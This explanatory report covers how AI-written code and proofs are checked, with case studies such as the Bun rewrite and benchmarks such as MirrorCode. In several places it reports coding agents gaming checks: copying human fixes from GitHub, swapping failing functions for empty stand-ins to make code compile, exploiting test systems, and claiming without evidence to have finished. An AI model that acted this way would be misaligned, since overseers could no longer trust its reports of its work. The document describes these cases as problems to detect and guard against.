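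AI agents have also passed tests in ways the testers did not intend. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human solution on GitHub, the public website that hosts the projects, and METR excluded those runs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two ways to prevent this: running the benchmark without internet access, and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. METR also checked whether any agent had written code that merely produced the answers the tests expected. None had, but the agents couldn't see the tests. An AI working on a programmer's own project often can, which gives it an opportunity to write such code that METR's agents lacked.

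Whether a copied solution counts as an error depends on who is using it. A programmer who wants a bug fixed may be happy with a fix that somebody else wrote, but a forecaster who counts it as a success will overestimate how well the AI does on unsolved problems.

### What does a proof checker guarantee?

A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, whereas a proof covers every case within the scope of its theorem. In Lean, a person or an AI writes both the theorem and the proof in a precise formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and axioms (the system's basic assumptions). Unless the core program has a bug, letting an AI make thousands of attempts does not make the proof it ends up with any more likely to be invalid.

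But the checker can't confirm that the theorem means what its author says it means. For example, nobody has proved the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version would state that beyond any given number there is a p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If somebody mistakenly wrote that p or p + 2 is prime, the theorem would follow at once from the proven fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that the conjecture had been proved.

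Real mistakes of this kind can be much harder to spot. The error may be in a definition that the theorem relies on, or in an assumption that no object satisfies, which makes the theorem true but applicable to nothing. If the same AI writes the theorem and the proof, retrying becomes dangerous again, because versions of the theorem that are accidentally easy are the most likely to get a proof. The reader also has to confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and leaves no step unfinished, but Lean can list these on request. Even so, the expert only has to read the theorem and its definitions, which may take up a page, instead of a proof that may run to a hundred pages.

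In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results that one of its models had found and formalised in Lean. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean could not have caught this, because it doesn't compare proofs with the published literature.

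On 6 October OpenAI published a far larger set of results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

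A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI's checks before publication had missed them. A proof checker would have rejected the step with the sign error.

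Errors are also more likely because OpenAI published the successes from such a large number of attempts. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them. If it also produced a wrong proof that looked right on 1% of the other problems, the release would include about 36 wrong results, or one in ten for a release of this size, unless a further check removed them. Lean can remove the wrong results among those with formal proofs, but the others depend on expert readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs that haven't been formalized will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

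Expert readers have many manuscripts to check. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had recognised the difficulty of checking proofs months earlier. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented its model's attempts at ten research problems, said that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

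Formalising a proof may not add much to the computing needed to find it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and then 17 hours, about a fifth as long, on formalisation and verification. Other proofs may be harder to formalise, particularly in fields where Lean's library does not yet define the objects in the theorem. Somebody has to write those definitions first, and an expert has to check them.

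### How many errors do AI reviewers miss?

Most work has neither thorough tests nor a formal theorem, so the only automatic check is another AI that reviews the output. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a comparison between AI reviewers and people. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks.

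The review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. If the engineers were right, the AI agents missed at least 49, or about a fifth. The largest difference was in tests that cover too little, the flaw that matters most for false acceptances because it lets wrong code through. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

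The true miss rate could be higher or lower. The engineers saw the AI's analysis after forming their own view, which may have brought the two sets of answers closer together. Neither group fully reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed broken tasks there. Judging whether a benchmark task is fair also differs from reviewing a patch, although both involve comparing code with a written request.

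A model that reviews its own code may have the same blind spots it had when writing it. If it misreads an ambiguous request while writing the code, it may well misread it the same way while reviewing, and approve code that does the wrong thing. A reviewer from another company is probably better, but the companies train their models on much of the same public material. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all memorised parts of the benchmark. This overlap in training data makes shared mistakes more likely but doesn't show how common they are.

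A user can roughly estimate a reviewer's miss rate by planting errors in finished work and counting how many the reviewer misses. This estimate may be too low, because planted errors can be easier to spot than the ones an AI makes.

### When to pay for a better check

An AI reviewer doesn't have to settle every case. The ICML paper *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with two checks. The weak check is cheap and scores each output between 0 and 1. The strong check, such as an expert's review, is expensive but settles whether the output is right. The problem is deciding which outputs need the strong check.

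Suppose an AI reviewer's score is the probability that an output is right, and a person can determine for $10 whether it is. Accepting a wrong output costs $500. Rejecting a right one wastes $100, because a person then redoes the task. At a score of 50%, accepting costs $250 on average and rejecting costs $50, so the $10 check is cheapest. Accepting at 99% or rejecting at 5% costs only $5 on average. The cheapest rule is therefore to reject outputs that score below 10%, accept those above 98%, and send the rest to the person. If a wrong output costs $5,000, the upper threshold rises to 99.8%.

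Kiyani and colleagues prove that some rule with two thresholds like these is always at least as good as any other rule if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, nine in ten of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. The scores also need to be sharp, meaning that many are close to 0% or 100%. If half of all outputs are right, a reviewer that gives every output a score of 50% is calibrated but useless, since the person still has to check everything.

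Real scores may not be calibrated, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes. The user sets limits on the false acceptance and false rejection rates. When a strong check shows that an output above the upper threshold was wrong, the algorithm raises that threshold. When the check finds a wrong output that the threshold would have stopped, the algorithm lowers the threshold a little. The algorithm also sends a small random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring outputs for a strong check. Without these spot checks, if the AI reviewer gave every output a high score, the algorithm would accept them all and nobody would find out how many were wrong.

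With spot checks, the algorithm keeps both error rates within the user's limits, plus a margin that shrinks as the number of outputs grows. This holds no matter how poor the weak check is, because poor scores only lead to more strong checks. Fewer spot checks save money but widen the margin.

The algorithm was tested on small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. A single wrong digit usually ruined the puzzle. The limits in the table apply to both error rates.

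| Checking rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm with a 1% limit | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm with a 5% limit | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm with a 20% limit | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% limit, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The algorithm solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while giving every answer a strong check solved 63.5% with 2.8 per problem. The weak check's scores were less decisive on these problems, so more answers needed a strong check. Difficult professional work is likely to have the same problem.

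The limits also apply only on average across all outputs. An overall false acceptance rate of 1% could include a 10% rate on one uncommon type of task, because the algorithm uses only the score, not the type of task. It also assumes the strong check is always right, but human experts make mistakes. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. If the expert misses errors, the algorithm will count those outputs as correct and may set the threshold for accepting others too low.

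## How large a job can an unreliable AI finish when it can test its own work?

The calculations so far assume that each attempt covers a whole task and then passes or fails. But an AI agent that can run tests while it works can build part of a program, see which tests fail, repair that part and carry on, so a mistake may waste a few minutes of work instead of the whole attempt.

Suppose a job takes 200 steps and the AI gets each step wrong 2% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the AI succeeds less than 2% of the time. Now suppose it runs tests after every step, and the tests catch 95% of its mistakes, which it then repairs. Only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake behind, and the AI succeeds about 82% of the time. The repairs add little work, since it makes only about four mistakes. But if the tests catch only half of the mistakes, the success rate is about 13%.

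The tests can come from a person, an older version of the software, or the AI itself. After each change, the agent runs the old tests as well as the new ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this works best when the AI can improve the software bit by bit and good tests are fairly easy to write and easy to run. An AI may repeat its misunderstandings in the tests it writes, as it may when it reviews its own code, so he suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests, or having the AI improve its tests as it goes.

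### Why AI improves faster at checkable work

A task that is easy to check helps an AI both in training and when it does the work. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This takes far more attempts than people could score by hand, so developers need tasks that a program can score. They can also use the scores to compare versions of a system.

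Developers can create such tasks. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes a method that automatically turns existing software projects into training exercises, in which an AI must rebuild a program from scratch and the result can be checked by software. According to the paper, a shortage of these exercises is one reason coding agents have been better at small repairs than at building whole programs.

The second benefit comes when the AI can run the check itself. This isn't always possible, even for tasks that are easy to score in training. For example, a developer can ask an AI to predict the result of an old experiment and mark the answer, but an AI predicting the result of a new experiment has nothing to compare its answer with. Greenblatt thinks AI does much better on tasks it can check itself than on tasks that only the developer can check, and that the difference between tasks only the developer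 can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. He bases this on his impression from using the systems, not on measurements. If he is right, being able to run the tests during the work matters more than the extra training.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's estimates are for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need ideas that aren't already on the internet. He thought that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. This assumes the AI can spend about what it would cost to pay a person to do the work.

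That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's general set of software tasks, and he considered a gap of well over 100 times plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times. He thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's set, so the horizon on checkable tasks would be more like 40 to 60 times the horizon on everyday work.

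The horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter than at 50%. Greenblatt says a 50% horizon mostly reflects the AI being able to do some tasks and not others, rather than failing at random on each task. Retrying a failed project is therefore unlikely to help much, for the same reason that retries added so little in Huang's records.

His evidence includes two software projects he gave to an AI system with almost no supervision. Each would have taken people 3 to 30 person-years, and the system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the result matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. In the other, he expected something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low, although he later found methods that he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable.

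Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions on what to pursue, which measures to use and how to set up the work, and he reused much of this for other tasks. He also had to remind the AI of its priorities, tell it to keep going when it stopped too early, and ask it to clean up its code. He thinks 15 minutes of advice every day or so would have helped a lot, because the AI made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project. He didn't name the projects, so others can't judge the results.

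A third task was easy to check but hard to make progress on. Greenblatt asked the system to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. The system made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. It could measure every change, but it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

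A commenter on his post objected that these long horizons may partly reflect how easily such jobs split into pieces. Someone copying an existing program with a list of failing tests can pick one test, see what the original program does and make the new one do the same, without understanding the whole project. A long line of people who each worked for a few days could therefore finish a job that would take one person a year. They would probably also make many mistakes on anything the tests didn't cover and leave code that was hard to maintain, as AI does on these jobs. On this view the AI's real horizon is nearer a few days or a week, and it should do much worse on projects that are hard to hand over in pieces.

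Greenblatt largely agreed and accepted that the horizon was probably more like a few days by that definition, but he replied that a short horizon would then matter more than it seems to. An AI that could match a series of people who each work for one week, with up to about 100 times the usual amount of labour, might speed up AI research a great deal. AI may also become better than people at working this way, because it can read a project's notes quickly. Both sides expect AI to do well on large, checkable jobs that split up easily, and they mainly disagree about how far that success will carry over to other work.

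### A compiler and a translated program

Other projects show more clearly who supplies the tests and what the person still does. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

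Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote none of the compiler himself and spent most of his effort on the tests and the system around it. He found good test collections, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a new kind of mistake. He wrote that the check has to be nearly perfect, or the AI will solve the wrong problem.

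Carlini's tests stopped being useful when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous job rather than hundreds of small ones. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in how the new compiler handled the selected files. This gave the agents many small tests again, so each could look for a different bug.

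The compiler still has serious limits. It uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output there was too large. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

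The largest documented case began with a program that already had thorough tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work alone. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so both this account and Carlini's come from people who work for the company that makes the AI.

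Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. On one platform, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate comparisons. The Rust compiler was another check, because it rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in the old version. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong.

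The first complete draft didn't work. Once the agents had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked through them. When the full tests first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and the tests eventually passed on all six platforms.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. During the 11 days he mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Once, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He fixed this by giving the reviewers a stricter rule instead of correcting the code himself. Before merging, he read much of the new code beside the original and confirmed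 that the tests were really running.

The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year. At the $120 an hour that Ord used, and 2,000 hours a year for each engineer, that would cost $720,000, so the AI cost about 23% as much. That is a good saving, but the AI's share was only 3% in the worked example. At 23%, an AI would need to succeed more than about a quarter of the time to save money once the cost of checking is included. Sumner also says that Bun would never have paid engineers to do the work, because all other work would have had to wait.

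The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has since fixed. One of them, caused by a temporary value the AI had left in the code, cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached. The tests had passed anyway. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the translated version since June. Willison (2026) found in his own copy the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released, which supports Sumner's account.

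### Rebuilding programs without the source code

Case studies like these can't show how often AI succeeds, since people are more likely to write about projects that worked. METR and Epoch AI therefore built a benchmark in which AI must recreate 25 existing programs. According to Epoch AI, the AI can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It also gets example tests and a tool that scores its work against them.

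The original program provides the correct answers, so nobody has to write them. An attempt succeeds only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the AI while it works. People choose the programs and set up the tests, but they don't help the AI during the attempt.

The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks a person without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At $120 an hour, that person would cost between about $10,000 and $80,000, so the attempt cost less than 3% as much. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests. The benchmark's rule counts them as failures, but the test they failed was on an obscure date command that hardly matters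 to a user.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported the overall scores in June 2026. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. When a model failed a task, it usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. No model solved any of the largest programs, even though one attempt at a program of that size ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that some of the successes were on programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, but it couldn't rule out that having seen the code helped.

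Models did much worse on a similar benchmark. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small tools to the SQLite database. No model fully rebuilt any of them, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The models received each program and its documentation but no example tests, so they had to write their own. That may explain part of the difference, but the two benchmarks also used different programs, so comparing them doesn't show how much the example tests helped.

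Tests can also mislead an AI that spends days trying to pass them. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave leading coding agents 20 very long tasks. The agents solved fewer than 30%, and in 13.8% of runs they tried to exploit the test system instead of doing the intended work. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build other AI agents from written requirements, and none came close to meeting the requirements. Some fitted their work to the examples they could see, and some claimed without evidence to have finished. Greenblatt and Carlini used reminders, extra tests and changes of instructions partly to guard against this kind of behaviour.

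### When a 3% success rate is enough

An AI can judge whether it is getting closer to a solution by how many tests its work passes. It gets much less of this feedback when writing a mathematical proof. Lean can identify a step that fails, but not whether the AI's approach will ever work.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Of the five AIs tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

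Each AI had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. If GPT-6 Astra spent the full $300 every time, its 68 attempts cost $20,400, or $10,200 for each problem it solved. At $120 an hour, $10,200 would pay for about two weeks of a person's time. A mathematician would be very unlikely to settle one of these problems in that time, so the AI was probably good value even though it failed 97% of the time.

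This depends on nobody having to read the failed attempts. If every attempt had ended in a written proof that an expert needed ten hours to judge, checking would have added $81,600 and raised the cost per solved problem to $51,000. With Lean, an expert only has to check the formal statement. Here people wrote the statements in advance, so they did that work once for all five AIs, and none of the AIs could choose an easier theorem to prove.

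People and AI systems have solved 17 of the 68 problems since the benchmark's launch, according to Epoch AI (2026). This count includes solutions found without AI and leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate. A large part of the set was evidently solvable soon after Bloom chose it.

### Is the forecast for the end of 2026 on track?

The AI's work on Bun is the best evidence for Greenblatt's forecast of a 50% horizon of years to decades on checkable software tasks. Sumner estimated that the job was about three years of engineering work, and the AI finished it within a few months of the forecast. But this was a single success, with an unusually good set of tests and a supervisor who knew the program better than anyone. It shows that AI can do some jobs of this size with help, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed at half of them alone.

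The June benchmark scores are less favourable. Epoch AI thinks the most complex programs in the set would take a person months, and every model failed on the largest ones. Under the strict rule that a program must pass every test, that would put the 50% horizon at weeks, or perhaps a month or two. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

The budgets were also much smaller than in Greenblatt's estimate, which is for an AI that can spend as much as a person would cost. Three months of a person's time costs about $62,000 at $120 an hour, and the 19-day attempt cost $2,600, about 4% of that. An AI that fails at that price might succeed with 20 times as much money, or it might keep breaking old features as it adds new ones, as Carlini's compiler did. Nobody has yet published results from a set of year-long projects with budgets of that size, and no published project comes close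 to decades of work.

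## Have programmers produced more with AI they must check?

Bun and the C compiler were unusual jobs because tests could check nearly all of the work. Most programmers work on existing projects where the tests cover only part of what matters and a colleague has to approve each change. If that checking takes up the time AI saves, programmers may write far more code without finishing much more software.

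Researchers have measured AI's effect on programmers' output in several ways, from the time one task takes to the number of features or new versions a team completes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of this research, notes that "productivity" can mean any of these, or programmers' own impressions, which makes the results hard to compare. The studies agree more than they seem to, because the gains usually shrink as the measure gets closer to finished software.

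### Time spent on single tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers in early 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

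METR labelled recordings of the developers' screens. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and correcting its output took about 9% of their time. Without that 9%, the tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. In the cost model, prompting and waiting are part of the cost of an attempt, which was much higher than the price of the computing because a person had to take part.

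The trial was small, and people who have worked on a project for years may gain less from AI help than newcomers. The tools also changed quickly. Over the following months, many developers began handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so METR started another trial in August 2025.

The new trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The ten developers who had taken part before took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

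METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers withheld the tasks where AI helps most from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. With AI, four of them take half an hour and the other six still take two hours, so AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 14. If the developer keeps those four tasks out, the trial will show no effect.

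Some developers also refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR calls the results very weak evidence of how much more AI was helping than in the earlier trial, and a likely lower bound on its effect.

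But a lower bound on the time saved isn't a lower bound on the value gained. Some developers told METR that they chose different tasks when they could use agents, and a task that AI speeds up tenfold may not have been worth doing without it.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, asking separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the display may hardly matter to the project.

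Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who responded may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

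Timing one person on one task also misses any extra work the code causes later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested for this in a randomised trial. Developers who used AI had a 30.7% shorter median time on a set programming task. Other developers then extended the code by hand, and their times did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. But those times varied so much that the trial was too small to rule out a real difference.

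### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at each stage from writing code to releasing software. It compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Synchronous agents edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Asynchronous agents work alone and submit a pull request.

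The main measure was the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Developers made about 40% more commits after adopting autocomplete, 140% more after adding synchronous agents, and 180% more with all three kinds of tool. But releases, the packaged versions that a project gives its users, rose by only 30%. The table compares output before and after adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
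|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers chose when to adopt a tool, so the researchers needed a comparison group. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool. They used that developer's output from one year earlier because many programmers were using AI without leaving any public trace by 2025, and a comparison group from the same year would have included some of them. People may also adopt a tool just as they become busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

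The 180% figure is an average of each developer's own percentage change, so total output didn't necessarily rise by 180%. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Less active developers did in fact have larger gains.

The estimate for releases leaves out anyone who made no release in the weeks before adopting the tool, so it covers only about 7,300 of the roughly 57,000 people who adopted GitHub's asynchronous agent. The study also covers only public projects. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of them are paid consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and supplied some of the data.

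The researchers explain the shrinking gains with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because a baker can usually use one in place of the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a shop with 100 left shoes and ten right ones can sell only ten pairs. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage, such as code, and the human effort needed to turn it into the output of the next. This is much closer to the shoes than to the butter and margarine, so more code is of limited use unless people can also do more of the later work.

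Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. In the researchers' model, the output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ).

Here ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is −3 when σ is 0.25. θ measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one. For example, 1% more code raises the output of the next stage by about 0.5% if θ is 0.5.

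With that value of θ, doubling the code raises the output of the next stage by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, and another stage of the same kind would reduce that gain to 10%. But doubling both the code and the amount of later work people can do would double output. By this reasoning, a tool that halved review time could be worth more than one that wrote code ten times as fast.

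The formula holds human effort at each stage fixed, but programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the true limit may be looser. The researchers also fitted the elasticity to the shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so the fit can't confirm that human effort is the cause. For example, a project that releases a new version every month may put more changes into each one. Its commits would rise but its number of releases would not, even if human effort wasn't limiting releases.

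To see whether users got more software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in all but SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps had hardly any users. The researchers could not tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them.

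### What happened inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, including code, reviews, task lists and calendars. The sample changed between editions. The January edition covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, according to Jellyfish, and the August edition covered 718 companies. The November edition covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies, with 445 million recorded events up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

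The companies adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at companies that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet done so. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reported these average effects of AI agents from an edition that ran to March 2026:

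| Measure | Change after companies adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time to review and merge a pull request | +49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days |
| Review comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and larger features | No statistically significant change |

Reviewers also asked for changes to nearly twice as large a share of pull requests. The researchers counted completed software using the lists where companies record tasks and features, and found no change in the size or complexity of the listed items. Judging by those lists, companies don't seem to have used AI to take on bigger tasks while completing the same number.

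Companies decide when to adopt AI, and early adopters may be changing other things at the same time. Since 95% of the companies had agents by early 2026, few were left for comparison in the most recent months, when the agents were best. The lack of a statistically significant change also does not rule out a small gain in completed tasks, but a gain as large as the one in code would be harder to miss in such a large sample.

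*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a single company with a mandate to double output. Meeting such a target can add a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose each of 100 developers submits four pull requests a week, and each takes a colleague half an hour to review. Reviews then take 200 hours a week, the equivalent of five full-time reviewers. Twice as many pull requests would require ten reviewers, or 15 if AI-written changes took 50% longer to review. A target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so twice as many pull requests may not mean twice as much work done.

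*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, another company that sells data on engineering teams. In May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents (failures in running software) per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The rise in incidents per pull request suggests that reviewers and tests were letting more mistakes through. But these are trends from a company with a product to sell, without a randomised comparison.

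### How a little more work makes a much longer queue

In Chen and Stratton's data, pull requests rose by 23% and the share of employees who reviewed them rose by 14%. The companies' total employment did not change significantly, so each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests to review, yet a pull request took 49% longer to get through. A change that takes seven days to merge is probably waiting for most of that time, and even a little extra work can lengthen waits a lot when reviewers are already busy.

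Suppose a reviewer needs exactly ten minutes for each change, and changes arrive at random, one every 12.5 minutes on average. The reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 minutes before a review begins. If 8% more changes arrive, the average wait rises to about 32 minutes.

Uneven reviews also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can make the average task faster and still lengthen queues, because delay also depends on how much the tasks vary in length. Suppose AI makes nine out of ten changes tidy enough to review in five minutes, but the tenth contains a hidden fault and takes 50 minutes. The average review falls from ten minutes to 9.5. If the number of changes stays the same, the average wait still rises from 20 minutes to about 45, because everyone behind the faulty change has to wait.

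The additional 3.45 days per pull request are therefore a delay, not a measure of the time reviewers spend checking. Delay alone doesn't reduce output for long. If every feature arrives three days later than before, the company still completes as many features a month, as long as reviewers keep up with new pull requests. Output drops if reviewers keep falling further behind, or if developers lose time returning to work they had put aside days earlier.

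### Is review the real bottleneck?

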